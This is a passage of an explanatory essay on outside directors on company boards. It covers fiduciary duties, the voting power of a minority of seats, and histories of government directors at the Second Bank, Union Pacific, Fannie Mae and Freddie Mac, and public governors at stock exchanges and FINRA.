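# Public-interest and government-appointed directors on corporate boards

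## What a company board does and how outsiders get a seat

A board of directors has final authority over a company's business between shareholders' meetings. Shareholders normally elect all the directors. At some companies, though, a few directors are chosen by, or speak for, someone other than the shareholders, such as the workforce, a creditor, the state, or the general public. Governments have put such directors on the boards of railways, banks and power companies, and some people now propose the same for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. How much these directors can achieve depends on what a board does.

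### What a board decides

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. At large companies, salaried officers run the business under the direction of the board, which meets only a handful of times a year. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose corporate governance principles many countries use as a benchmark, lists the board's responsibilities: strategy, annual budgets, large investments and acquisitions, limits on risk, the integrity of the accounts, and choosing, paying and, if necessary, replacing the chief executive. Managers decide most other matters, including many that the public would regard as the company's conduct, such as how to design a product and when it is ready to sell.

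Managers also write most of the papers the board uses to make decisions. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This protection is reasonable for part-time directors, but it gives them little legal reason to check what the officers report unless something looks wrong.

Courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own summary of its company law, describes deference to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully. A critic outside the board is therefore unlikely to overturn a decision in court, which is a good part of the case for wanting a seat. However, a Delaware board can delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors, so a director whom colleagues leave off the risk committee, for example, may see only its conclusions.

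### One board or two

American and British companies have a one-tier board, on which executives and outside directors sit and vote together. Germany uses two boards. A management board runs the company "on its own responsibility", in the words of LawEuro's *Stock Corporation Act* (2021), an English version of the German statute. A supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. Nobody may belong to both boards, as Daimler Truck explains in an account of its own structure.

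According to the fuller translation on the legal database juris, the supervisory board appoints managers for up to five years at a time and can dismiss one early only for grave cause. It may not make management decisions itself, but certain types of transaction need its consent, and either the by-laws or the supervisory board must specify which. If it refuses consent, the managers can ask the shareholders' meeting to approve the transaction, which requires three quarters of the votes cast.

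An outsider on a German supervisory board helps to choose and oversee the managers but does not help run the firm, while on a one-tier board that person would vote alongside the chief executive on every matter before the board. German boards can also be large, which dilutes each vote. Boards with equal numbers of worker and shareholder seats have 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce, according to the Frankfurt School's *OECD Factbook Corporate Governance in Germany*.

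### Whom a director serves

Every director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company rather than for themselves or whoever appointed them. Care means being diligent and properly informed. Loyalty is harder for directors who hold a seat on someone else's behalf, because that party's interests may conflict with the company's.

The Delaware courts dealt with the point at length in April 2026, in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*. Footprint's Class A preferred shares came with a director of their own. When the company carried out a new financing on terms that the Class A investors objected to, they sued. Among other things, they argued that the agreement creating the seat implicitly required the Class A director to act in their best interests and to vote against any transaction that would harm them. The judge rejected this argument. He reasoned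 that because the agreement did not mention the director's duties, the ordinary law applied, which requires every director to serve the company and its stockholders as a whole. A director who also had to serve one class's interests would have conflicting obligations, and a director who favours the appointing investor over the other stockholders breaches their duty.

British law is similar but allows exceptions. Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to exercise independent judgment, which according to the Act's official notes means not subordinating their powers to the will of others. The exceptions are for conduct that the company's constitution authorises, or that follows from an agreement the company has entered into. RPC's *Oscars 2026* (2026), a law firm's commentary on directors' duties, gives the example of a clause that lets directors follow the instructions of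 whoever nominated them. Without such a clause, the usual rule applies. In Australia too, a nominator's expectations do not override the director's duties, as the law firm Corrs explains in *Conflicts of duty in consortium owned entities*.

Ordinary company law does not let directors put the public first. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that directors of a firm that large should manage it for the good of the whole economy, because investors typically hold shares in many companies and so gain from a healthy economy. The Delaware courts dismissed the claim and held that directors' duties are specific to the firm. A public-interest director on an ordinary Delaware board would be bound by the same rule.

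A company can choose otherwise in its charter, or founding document. Another Delaware court opinion describes how a purpose clause in the charter can fix what directors must pursue. A company can go further by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that this balancing applies even when directors approve a change of control, when an ordinary board must usually seek the best price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes this as a question no court had settled before. The whole board of a public benefit corporation therefore does at least part of a public-interest director's job.

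Some legal scholars find the general rule odd. Gelter and Helleringer, writing in the *University of Illinois Law Review*, ask why some countries require employee representatives on boards but seemingly forbid them to advocate strongly for employees' interests, a combination they say comes close to hypocrisy. They also cite behavioural research suggesting that directors feel beholden to whoever appointed them and want to keep their seats, whatever their legal duties. Sepe (2013), in *Intruders in the Boardroom*, goes further and calls undivided loyalty to common shareholders outdated and undesirable.

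On Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, a review of Gelter and Helleringer's article suggests that boards with worker or government directors function anyway because nobody has clearly defined a company's "best interests". These directors therefore have plenty of room to push for what they want, as long as they can plausibly argue that it is good for the company. They can easily defend safety spending that prevents lawsuits, but would find it much harder to defend a measure that plainly costs the company money and helps only outsiders.

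### Kinds of director, and how they get there

An independent director, such as a retired airline executive on a bank's board, has no job at the company or significant business ties to it. The term describes the director's distance from management, not whose interests the director represents. A constituency director is chosen by a single group, as with the Class A director at Footprint or the workers whom German employees elect to supervisory boards.

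A public-interest director holds a seat that exists to represent the general public, whoever makes the appointment. At each regional Federal Reserve Bank in the United States, for example, commercial banks elect three directors whose legal role is to represent the public. A government-appointed director is one whom a government body names, nominates or must approve. The US President, for instance, nominates the directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer. The same person can be both, but a finance ministry that has rescued a bank may want someone on the board mainly to protect the ministry's money.

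A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until July 2024. An observer's right to attend usually depends on an agreement with the company, and some legal systems restrict it. The German Stock Corporation Act generally bars anyone outside the management and supervisory boards from supervisory board meetings, except experts and others who come to give information on a particular item.

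An outsider's seat needs some legal basis. Sometimes a statute creates the seat for one company or industry, or a regulator requires it as a condition of approving a deal. A company's charter or by-laws can also create one. In Delaware, the charter may give the holders of any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, so a company could issue a special share to a public body or a trust and attach board seats to it. In Germany, the by-laws may let particular shareholders send delegates to the supervisory board, but these delegates may fill no more than a third of the shareholders' seats.

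### Four questions to ask about any such seat

A director's independence depends on who appoints them, who can remove them, and on what grounds. Removal at will keeps a director close to whoever holds that power. Removal only for cause, meaning misconduct or neglect, gives the director more freedom, including from the appointer. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares can normally dismiss a director with or without cause, but if one class of shares elected the director, only that class can do so without cause. In Germany, whoever delegated a supervisory board member can recall that person at any time. That arrangement may suit a government that wants its director to stand up to management, but not one that wants the director to stand up to ministers as well.

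A director may owe loyalty to the company alone, or a statute or charter may extend that duty to the public. The Class A investors at Footprint had settled who would choose their director but not to whom the director would owe loyalty, and they lost on that question.

Under the German act, managers must report to the supervisory board on the course of business at least quarterly, and on major transactions before they happen if possible. Any member of the board can demand a further report, though it goes to the whole board. Members must keep confidential reports and deliberations secret. The rules on passing on board papers vary between systems, and a government that appoints a director may learn far less than it expected.

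The last question is whether the director can vote, veto, or report to an authority outside the company. Directors may also have smaller procedural powers. Any member of a German supervisory board can demand a meeting, which must take place within two weeks of the chair calling it. If the chair does not act on the demand, the member can call the meeting personally. A Delaware board can act in writing without a meeting only if every director consents, and its charter or by-laws may restrict the practice further. One director can therefore force a discussion by refusing consent, though the refusal does not determine the outcome.

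### What one vote is worth

On a nine-member board that decides by simple majority, a lone public-interest director decides the outcome only when the other eight split four to four, assuming everyone attends and votes. If each of the eight is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, an even split occurs 27% of the time (70 of the 256 possible patterns). However, proposals that reach a board usually have management's backing. If each of the eight votes yes with 90% probability, the chance of a tie falls to about 0.5%, or roughly one vote in 220.

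| Chance that each other director votes yes | One seat in nine is decisive | Three seats in nine, voting together, are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 78% |
| 80% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 11% |

The figures are only a rough guide, because real directors talk to each other and read the same papers, so they do not vote independently. A bitterly contested merger might fall near the top row, and routine business might fall below the bottom one. The gain from holding three seats instead of one is large in every row.

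If the other eight directors split evenly on a plan, the ninth doesn't need to vote no to stop it. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs a majority of the directors present, so it fails even if the ninth director stays at home. The no vote makes a difference only because someone else in that seat might have voted yes.

Under the Delaware Code, a company's charter or by-laws may require more than a simple majority for a decision, and the charter may give a particular director extra votes. On a board of nine, two directors can block a decision that needs eight votes, and one can block a decision that needs all nine. A single seat can also affect how a court reviews a decision. The law firm Troutman reports in *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Cram-Down Financing and Fiduciary Duties* (2026) that five of Footprint's ten directors had a conflict of interest over the company's new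 financing, so the court applied its strict "entire fairness" test, which requires the defendants to prove that the deal was fair. If an unconflicted director had held one of those five seats, the conflicted directors would have been a minority.

Without special voting rules, a single seat is valuable mostly for what it lets a director do besides vote. The director reads papers that the public never sees and can question the chief executive in front of colleagues, some of whom may have the same doubt. The director can also have an objection recorded in the minutes, where a court or regulator may later find it. Managers who expect the objection to reach people outside the board may change the plan before the vote. This pressure depends on the director's right to disclose and willingness to use that right. That willingness may fade through co-optation, in which a body absorbs its overseers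 until they share its aims.

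## Directors named by the US President at privately owned companies

Congress has sometimes let the President appoint a minority of the directors of a privately owned company. It did so at the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, at the Union Pacific railway in the 1860s, and later at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee much of America's mortgage lending. All four depended on favours from Congress. The Bank held the government's money, the railway built its line with federal loans, and the two mortgage companies had federal charters that helped them borrow cheaply.

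The President eventually had five seats on each board. The table shows how often five directors voting together would decide the result, under the same rough assumptions as before.

| Company | Size of board | Votes the five decide if each other director is 50% likely to vote yes | Votes the five decide if each other director is 90% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank | 25 | 74% | 0.04% |
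| Union Pacific, after 1864 | 20 | 79% | 1.3% |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | 18 | 82% | 3.4% |

The five directors named by the President could seldom expect to outvote management on ordinary business. They were useful mainly because they could gather information and pass it on.

### The Second Bank and its exchange committee

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for twenty years, until March 1836. The Bank held the Treasury's deposits, moved federal money around the country without charge, and issued notes that the government accepted in payment. The government owned $7 million of the Bank's stock, a fifth of the total, so the President appointed five of the 25 directors, with the Senate's consent. Private stockholders elected the other 20. All served one-year terms.

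Seven directors made a quorum, so at a poorly attended meeting the US President's appointees could in theory have formed a majority. But many of the Bank's decisions never came before a full board. In 1817 the directors, including the government's, set up an exchange committee to buy bills of exchange, which were short-term trade debts that often fell due in another city or country. Merchants selling bills wanted an answer the same day, and a board of 25 could not meet daily. The original rules put the Bank's president, its cashier and three other directors on the committee, with the three rotating monthly. The rotation soon lapsed, and the Bank's president chose the members, who by the late 1820s served for three months at a time.

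The committee became a public issue after President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Bank in 1832 and won re-election. Jackson asked the government directors what they knew about the committee, and three of them replied in April 1833. Treasury Secretary Roger Taney sent their reply to Congress that December with his *Report from the Secretary of the Treasury*, which explained why he had stopped depositing federal money in the Bank.

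According to Taney, no government director had sat on the exchange committee since the start of 1833. The three directors told Jackson that the board had surrendered its lending powers to the committee, evidently so that nobody else could examine certain borrowers' accounts. They said that on one loan, the Bank had set aside its long-standing by-laws, and enough directors to block the loan had lost their chance to vote. Taney also accused the committee of secretly handling a deal over the government's 3% bonds. The Treasury had been ready to pay off the debt, but the deal left the country liable for it for longer.

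### The printing bills

Jackson next asked about money the Bank might have spent on influencing elections. That summer four of the five government directors, Henry Gilpin, John Sullivan, Peter Wager and Hugh McElderry, went through the Bank's expense book. They had asked the cashier for a clear statement at a board meeting but had not received one, so they worked from the individual bills and receipts.

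The Bank spent $3,766 on stationery and printing in the second half of 1829 and $29,980 in the first half of 1831. Its total for 1831 and 1832 was about $80,000, much of it for newspapers, pamphlets and reprinted speeches that supported the Bank. The Bank spent about $20,000 under two board resolutions that let its president publish whatever he thought useful. The four directors could find no account of who had received that $20,000 or what they had done with it.

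The four then moved that the cashier itemise the spending and that the board cancel the two resolutions. Only one other director present supported them. The board instead passed a motion expressing confidence in the Bank's president and asking him to continue. When the four tried to amend it, they lost by the same vote. They reported this to Jackson and added that only an agent he had directly authorised was likely to get a fuller account.

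The directors had no real chance of stopping the spending from within the board. But any director could inspect the expense book, and without the figures the four found there, Jackson would have had only suspicions. Taney used those figures in his report to Congress as proof that the Bank was spending money to gain political power. His first reason for moving the deposits, however, was the approaching end of the Bank's charter, which he argued would have justified the move on its own.

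The Bank's other directors gave a different account of the quarrel in a long reply, which The Spectator, a London weekly, summarised in January 1834. They said that soon after Jackson's election someone had made it clear to them that they should consider the new administration's political views when running the Bank. They said they had refused, and that everything since had been an attempt to ruin the Bank. If they were right, the government directors were collecting evidence for a President who had already decided what to do.

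### Whom the five served

Taney held that Congress had created the five seats so that guardians for the public could learn the Bank's business from the inside and report misconduct that might harm the public interest. He reasoned that the Bank was the government's agent, and that a prudent person would dismiss an agent who hid how he was using the money. Appointing these directors would be an "idle ceremony", he argued, if the Bank could move important business to a committee that excluded them.

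Some people also objected that the directors' disclosures breached the charter's protection of private customers' accounts. Taney replied that a bank does nearly all its business with individuals, so if nobody could disclose a transaction that involved a customer, nobody could prove that the Bank had misbehaved.

In a *Report* for the Senate's finance committee in February 1834, Daniel Webster rejected Taney's view of the five directors. He pointed out that the charter said only that the President and Senate would appoint them, and did not call them public directors or officers of the government. He argued that because they had the same votes and powers as the other twenty directors, they had the same duties, which they owed to the private stockholders as much as to the government. Webster agreed that they should warn the government if the Bank broke its charter, but he thought directors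 elected by the stockholders had the same obligation.

He wrote that if the charter had kept the five government directors out of ordinary business, one might infer that Congress meant them to be inspectors, but they voted on everything and so were managers like the rest. He also listed the supervision that the charter provided: the Treasury could regularly demand statements of the Bank's accounts, either house of Congress could inspect its books, and Congress or the President could take it to court. On this reading, the government did not need informants on the board.

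Webster's reading fits the charter's wording better and matches the Delaware ruling on Footprint's Class A director. Taney had the better practical point, since it is hard to see why the government would want five directors who could tell it only what it could learn elsewhere. Neither man was neutral, since Taney had carried out Jackson's policy and the Bank's printing bills for 1832 included an order for 63,000 copies of various items, including a speech by Webster.

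The finance committee returned to the matter later in 1834, after some of its members had spent weeks examining the books in Philadelphia. In his December *Report* on the visit, John Tyler wrote that the committee had found no concealment. The record of domestic bills lay before the board whenever it met to consider loans, and any director could ask to see the record of foreign bills. Losses on the committee's business had been remarkably small.

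This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of exclusion. A director who reads about a loan the following week can complain about it but can no longer vote against it. Tyler's own evidence also partly supports the government directors. He searched the minutes for a decision to end the monthly rotation and found none. If the Bank had kept to that rule, the government directors would have taken their turn. Charles Macalaster, who had become a government director by the time of Tyler's visit, thought the committee convenient but told Tyler that every director should serve on it in rotation. Tyler had also sat on the same Senate committee in February, when it first sided with the Bank, so he was not considering the dispute for the first time.

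### The Senate's answer

Gilpin, Sullivan, Wager and McElderry also put their case directly to Congress. All four signed the *Memorial of Henry D. Gilpin, John T. Sullivan and Peter Wager* in Philadelphia on 9 December 1833, six days after the date on Taney's report.

By then they needed the Senate's consent to serve another year. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, records that on 27 February 1834 the Senate rejected Gilpin by 24 votes to 20 (*23rd Congress > Senate > Vote 11*) and McElderry by 25 to 20 (vote 13). The Spectator reported in June that the Senate had refused all four of Jackson's nominees, that Jackson had declared he would nominate nobody else, and that senators were debating his long message on the subject in secret session. Jackson must have relented, or the Senate had already approved other directors, because Tyler's committee questioned two government directors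 that autumn.

The Senate recorded no reasons for its votes, but these men's reports had helped Taney justify moving the deposits, a move the Senate's finance committee had just condemned. The President had wanted directors who would report to him, but the Senate shared the power of appointment, so senators who disliked the reports could deny the directors another term. The one-year terms made this especially easy, because nobody had to prove misconduct or hold a removal hearing.

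Some senators evidently worried about what else the directors had been passing on. In January 1835 the Senate asked Jackson for any report by a government director about the Bank's loans to Senator George Poindexter, and for the name of the director responsible. Jackson began his reply, in a *Special Message*, by recalling that he had objected to earlier requests from the Senate. A director who could see politicians' debts and reported privately to the President gave the President power, whatever the director's motives. Taney had dealt with disclosures that exposed the Bank, but he had not explained what should stop a government director from exposing its customers.

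### Union Pacific: committee seats and a duty to report

Thirty years later, Congress settled several points that the Bank's charter had left open. The Union Pacific was to build the eastern part of the first railway to the Pacific, and the government lent it $16,000 to $48,000 in bonds per mile, depending on the terrain. The 1862 Act required the stockholders to elect at least 13 directors and the President to appoint two more, who could not own stock in the company. The stockholders elected 30 directors in October 1863, so the President's appointees had two of the board's 32 votes.

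In July 1864 Congress improved the company's terms in *An Act to amend an Act*. Among other things, the government exchanged its first mortgage on the railway for a second, so other lenders would have first claim if the company failed. The Act also strengthened the government's position on the board by giving the President five directors, alongside fifteen for the stockholders. Congress required every other director to hold fifty shares but exempted the government's five, who therefore had no personal financial stake in the share price.

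The 1864 Act also required the company to put at least one government director on every standing and special committee. This directly addressed Taney's complaint about the Second Bank, whether or not Congress had it in mind. Webster's objection no longer applied either, because the Act gave the government directors duties that the other directors did not have. They had to answer any questions from the Secretary of the Interior about the condition and management of the work, and report anything else his department ought to know. They also had to travel the line, whether finished or only surveyed, as often as necessary to know it fully. The board they were supposed to be watching decided what fee was reasonable for their time, and the company paid it along with their travelling expenses.

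On paper, this is the strongest of the three designs because the directors had a place on every committee, a named official to report to, and a legal defense if anyone accused them of disloyalty for reporting to that official.

### Crédit Mobilier and James Brooks

A group of the railway's leading shareholders also controlled a construction company, Crédit Mobilier of America. Through intermediaries, the railway hired it to build the line at prices well above the cost of the work. The construction company's shareholders took the profits, leaving the railway with heavy debts, including those to the government. Oakes Ames, a Massachusetts congressman in the group, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress on very favourable terms.

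Government directors had a seat on each of the Union Pacific's committees, but this gave them no right to see the accounts of the railway's contractor. They could compare the price per mile in the construction contracts with an engineer's estimate, which gave them reason for suspicion. The books that would have proved who was profiting, however, belonged to the contractor. The managers of the Second Bank had moved business from the board to a committee, whereas at the Union Pacific the profits went to a separate company.

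The scandal broke in the newspapers in 1872, and two House committees investigated. One looked at the finances of the two companies and the other at the conduct of congressmen. Blake's *The Pacific Railroads and the Government* (1878) lists both reports among its sources.

The second committee also investigated a government director, James Brooks, a Democratic congressman from New York whom President Andrew Johnson had appointed to the Union Pacific board in 1867. Soon after his appointment, Brooks obtained shares in Crédit Mobilier and had them put in his son-in-law's name. The committee recommended that the House expel both him and Ames. On 27 February 1873, two months before Brooks died, the House censured them instead. Its resolution condemned Brooks for using his positions as a government director and a congressman to get the shares.

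The ban on shareholding was sensible but too narrow. It covered only stock in the railway, and Brooks profited through the railway's contractor. A rule that also covered directors' relatives and any firm doing business with the railway would have prohibited the arrangement, if someone had been able to enforce it. The President appointed the directors and the Secretary of the Interior read their reports, but neither had much reason to look into a director's family investments.

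One corrupt director doesn't prove much about the others. The government directors sent regular reports to the Secretary of the Interior, and Congress kept the seats after the scandal. But the case does show that a director can have every formal power to inform the government and still have a private reason to keep quiet. Gilpin and his colleagues at the Bank, by contrast, were willing to report but then could not stay in office.

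### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: seats without a separate duty

When Congress next gave the President board seats to fill on a large scale, it dropped most of the special duties. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 as a government agency to make home loans cheaper and easier to get, and in 1968 turned it into a private company with shareholders and a federal charter. Fannie Mae and its smaller rival Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, guarantee them and sell them on to investors. According to Inman (2007), a property news service, both charters provided for 18 directors, including five appointed by the President.

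The five served until the next annual shareholders' meeting, and the President could dismiss them sooner only for good cause. They owed the company the same duties as the thirteen directors whom the shareholders elected. Unlike the Union Pacific directors, they had no duty to report to a member of the cabinet and no guaranteed place on each committee. In effect, Congress had accepted Webster's description of a presidential appointee. The government supervised the companies by other means, from 1992 through a dedicated regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight.

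Both companies then had to correct years of false accounts, starting with Freddie Mac in 2003. In a report that December, the regulator criticised Freddie Mac's whole board for complacency, saying that directors had let the company's past success influence their judgement and had accepted management's explanations too readily. The regulator thought that shareholder-elected directors tended to stay too long. Presidential appointees served for little more than a year on average, which it considered too short to play a meaningful role.

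The regulator found serious accounting faults at Fannie Mae in 2004. FHFA's *News Releases* records that the regulator, FHFA's predecessor, classed the company as significantly undercapitalised for the third quarter of that year. The regulator also made a second agreement with the board to repair internal controls, governance and accounting systems. Its final report, in May 2006, blamed the directors for failing to stay properly informed or act independently of the chief executive, Franklin Raines. A separate inquiry, which the board had commissioned from the former senator Warren Rudman, put more of the blame on management, concluding that managers gave the board incomplete and at times misleading information about accounting.

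The two findings are compatible. Directors who depend on managers for their papers will miss what the managers leave out unless they look for it themselves, as Gilpin and his colleagues did with the Bank's receipts. Presidential appointees at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the same papers as the other directors but less time to learn how to read them. A newcomer needs months to understand how such a company accounts for its financial contracts, which takes up most of a one-year term. Reappointment could have solved this, but only if the White House had cared who held the seats.

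### Why the seats disappeared

By 2004 the White House wanted to end presidential appointments to the companies' boards, and when the appointees' terms ended that year, President George W. Bush named no successors. His administration argued that shareholders should choose all the directors of a company they own. It also worried that presidential appointments encouraged investors to believe that the government stood behind the companies' debts, a belief that let the companies borrow more cheaply and grow larger than they otherwise could. The administration asked Congress for a stronger regulator instead.

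The companies had many supporters in Congress. In June 2004, 76 House Democrats accused the administration of maligning the companies in public statements to raise their borrowing costs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House Accused of Attacking Agencies*. A Treasury spokeswoman replied that it only wanted a "world-class regulator" for them. The seats remained in the charters during this dispute but were vacant. In May 2007, all five of Fannie Mae's were still vacant, according to Inman, and its board had 11 members.

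The administration had some reason to worry about investors. A presidential appointee's presence on a board can reassure lenders, even if the appointee has no power to promise them anything. A government that appoints directors to oversee a private company may therefore end up lending the company its credit. However, investors cared more about the companies' other ties to the government, such as their charters and a line of credit at the Treasury, which remained after the directors had gone.

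Congress abolished the seats in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of July 2008. The Act amended both charters so that shareholders would elect each company's whole board, which would have 13 members unless the regulator set another number. It also replaced the old regulator with a stronger one, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which could take over either company if it got into serious trouble.

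### Government control since 2008

Within six weeks, on 6 September 2008, FHFA put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which the regulator runs a failing company itself. In its statement of reasons, FHFA said that the companies had too little capital for the falling housing market and could no longer steady that market or meet their affordable housing goals. National Mortgage News reported that the agency dismissed both boards and their chairmen at the same time. Ten days later, FHFA (2008) named John Koskinen to chair Freddie Mac and Philip Laskawy to chair Fannie Mae, and ordered both companies to form new boards.

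These boards differ legally from all the earlier ones. Fannie Mae's *Board of Directors* explains that the agency took over all the powers of the company's directors, officers and shareholders. It then set up a new board and gave it some of those powers. The directors serve on behalf of the agency as conservator and, according to Fannie Mae's annual reports, owe fiduciary duties to no one else. Taney had wanted five guardians of the public interest on a private board, whereas since 2008 a government agency has been able to choose all the directors.

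For years the head of FHFA did not sit on the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Senate confirmed Bill Pulte as the agency's director in March 2025, and within a week he had made himself chairman of both companies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA director named chair of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2025). American Banker counted eight directors removed from Fannie Mae's board and six from Freddie Mac's. Bisnow reported that each board gained four new members, including Pulte. One of Fannie Mae's new members was FHFA's general counsel. Another, a SpaceX engineer who also had a role in the administration's cost-cutting drive, resigned within days.

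People close to Freddie Mac told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Pulte also dismissed its chief executive, Diana Reid, who had held the post only since the previous September. American Banker's *FHFA replaces Freddie Mac board member, assigns audit role* reports that after that first week, the agency replaced another Freddie Mac director and appointed one of the recent arrivals, a partner at an investment firm, to the company's audit group.

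In a letter dated 31 March and published by Senator Reed's office (2025), a group of senators accused Pulte of removing a majority of the nonpartisan directors at both companies and replacing them with himself, business associates and "partisan loyalists". They said that this did not appear to be consistent with federal law or regulation, and asked him to explain. Pulte had a strong case that he had the power to remove directors. According to American Banker, the new directors serve until the next annual election unless they resign or the agency replaces them first, which is close to removal at will.

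It is harder to say what such a board is for. A board normally checks the managers, and a regulator checks the board. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the same official now heads the regulator, chairs both boards and can replace any director who disagrees with him. The agency can easily find out what the companies are doing and stop what it dislikes. But a director who thinks the agency is making a mistake can raise it only with the official who can end their appointment. The companies also still have private shareholders, and no director has a duty to them.

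## Public governors on stock exchange and self-regulatory boards

Brokers originally ran the stock exchanges that regulated them, the reverse of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where a regulator ended up running the companies it regulated. Such an exchange is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government regulator's oversight.

### Why exchanges police their own members

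The New York Stock Exchange began as a private club of brokers. A broker who failed to pay for shares hurt the other members first, so they had good reason to make rules and expel anyone who broke them. When Congress regulated exchanges in 1934, it kept this system and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee it. The members knew the business better than civil servants did, and they paid for the policing. But they had little reason to act against a practice that made money for all of them at their customers' expense.

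Public governors, as these bodies often call their public-interest directors, began as a response to scandal. Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, had stolen from customers and from a fund for the families of dead members, and the thefts came to light when his brokerage collapsed in March 1938. Under pressure from the SEC, the exchange hired a full-time president and gave the public three of roughly thirty seats on its board. One of the three, the university president Robert Hutchins, resigned later that year because his colleagues would not look further into who had known about the thefts.

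The next large reform came after the late 1960s, when brokers took on more trades than their clerks could process and many firms failed. In 1972 the exchange replaced its 33-member board with a board of 21, with ten public directors, ten industry directors and a full-time chairman.

### The test Congress wrote in 1975

Three years later Congress made outside directors a legal requirement. The law's text on govinfo, the federal government's document site, requires an exchange's rules to provide that "one or more directors shall be representative of issuers and investors". Issuers are the companies and public bodies whose shares or bonds people trade. These directors may not be associated with a member of the exchange or with any broker or dealer. Securities associations, which regulate brokerage firms across many markets, must meet the same requirements, according to the copy of their section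 on Justia.

In the same clause, Congress required that members have "fair representation" in choosing directors and running the organisation's affairs, but it guaranteed everyone else only one seat. That seat could go to an executive of a listed company, whose interests may differ from those of a small investor. The clause also gave these directors no special duty, such as the Union Pacific directors' duty to report to the Secretary of the Interior.

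Since 1975, Congress has required exchanges to submit nearly all rule changes to the SEC for approval. It also gave the SEC the power to amend exchange rules itself. Both powers cover the rules on who sits on an exchange's board.

The history of brokers' commissions suggests that SEC intervention mattered more than the addition of public directors. The New York exchange had long made its members charge fixed minimum rates, and it continued to for three years after the ten public directors joined its board. The SEC ended the practice in May 1975, over the exchange's resistance. According to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, the SEC had to report regularly to Congress on the effects of ending fixed rates until the end of 1976.

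### The NASD after 1996

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) regulated most American brokerage firms and also owned Nasdaq, the electronic stock market. Dealers on Nasdaq quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference. In the early 1990s they routinely avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many stocks, which kept that difference at 25 cents or more.

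In August 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had failed to act on signs of this practice and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. A committee under Warren Rudman had already recommended separating the NASD's regulatory work from its market, which the NASD did in 1996. In its settlement with the SEC, the NASD also agreed to fill at least half the seats on its boards with public and other non-industry members and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

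Spreads narrowed soon afterwards, but little of the change was due to the new governors. In 1997 the SEC introduced rules that forced dealers to display customers' better-priced orders, and private lawsuits and a Justice Department case had also made it legally risky for dealers to keep spreads wide.

### FINRA and the municipal bond board today

In 2007 the NASD and the part of the New York exchange that regulated brokerage firms merged to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), which Congress created in 1975, writes rules for firms that deal in or advise on the bonds of states, cities and other local bodies.

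| | FINRA | MSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Public members | 11 | 8 |
| Industry members | 10 | 7 |
| Chief executive's seat | 1 | None |
| Who chooses the public members | The board, from a nominating committee's candidates | The board |
| Usual term | Three years | Four years |

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors, but they need not be a majority of the whole board. With 11 of 22 seats, they can block a motion by voting together, assuming a simple majority decides, but they cannot pass one alone. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board may have up to 25 members, with the industry still limited to ten seats, so adding one public governor would give them a majority.

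FINRA bars public governors from having any material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organisation. The MSRB's public seats are open to a wider range of people. MSRB's *About the Board of Directors* lists representatives of investors and of the public bodies that issue bonds, along with members of the public who know the market. A city finance officer may therefore hold a public seat while having a professional interest in cheap borrowing.

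FINRA's board appoints its own public governors, while member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. Bond Case Briefs' *MSRB Seeks Board of Directors Applicants for FY 2027* (2025) describes a similar process at the MSRB, where the sitting board planned to elect two public and two industry members. Neither the SEC nor any investors' group chooses the public members of these boards. This limits politicians' influence, but it also lets a board choose successors who resemble its current members. A FINRA public governor who wants a second term has some reason to stay on good terms with colleagues.

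Under its rules, the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB) can expel a member for wilfully breaking the law, abusing their authority or harming the public interest or the board's own interests. Two thirds of the whole board must agree, including a majority of the public members, so the seven industry members cannot remove a public member by themselves.

After the financial crisis, Congress gave public members a majority on the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In a 2020 filing to the SEC, the MSRB proposed cutting its board from 21 members to 15 and requiring public members to have been out of the industry for five years (MSRB, 2020). A Senate bill would now give the industry a majority instead and have the SEC appoint the chair and all the members of the first new board, according to Congress.wiki's *Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board Reform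 Act of 2026* (2026).

### Richard Grasso's pay

In 2003, half of the New York Stock Exchange's non-management directors represented the public. One of them, former New York State comptroller H. Carl McCall, chaired the pay committee and a special committee on the exchange's governance. Richard Grasso, the exchange's chairman and chief executive, was responsible for regulating Wall Street firms, and the heads of some of those firms sat on the board that decided his pay.

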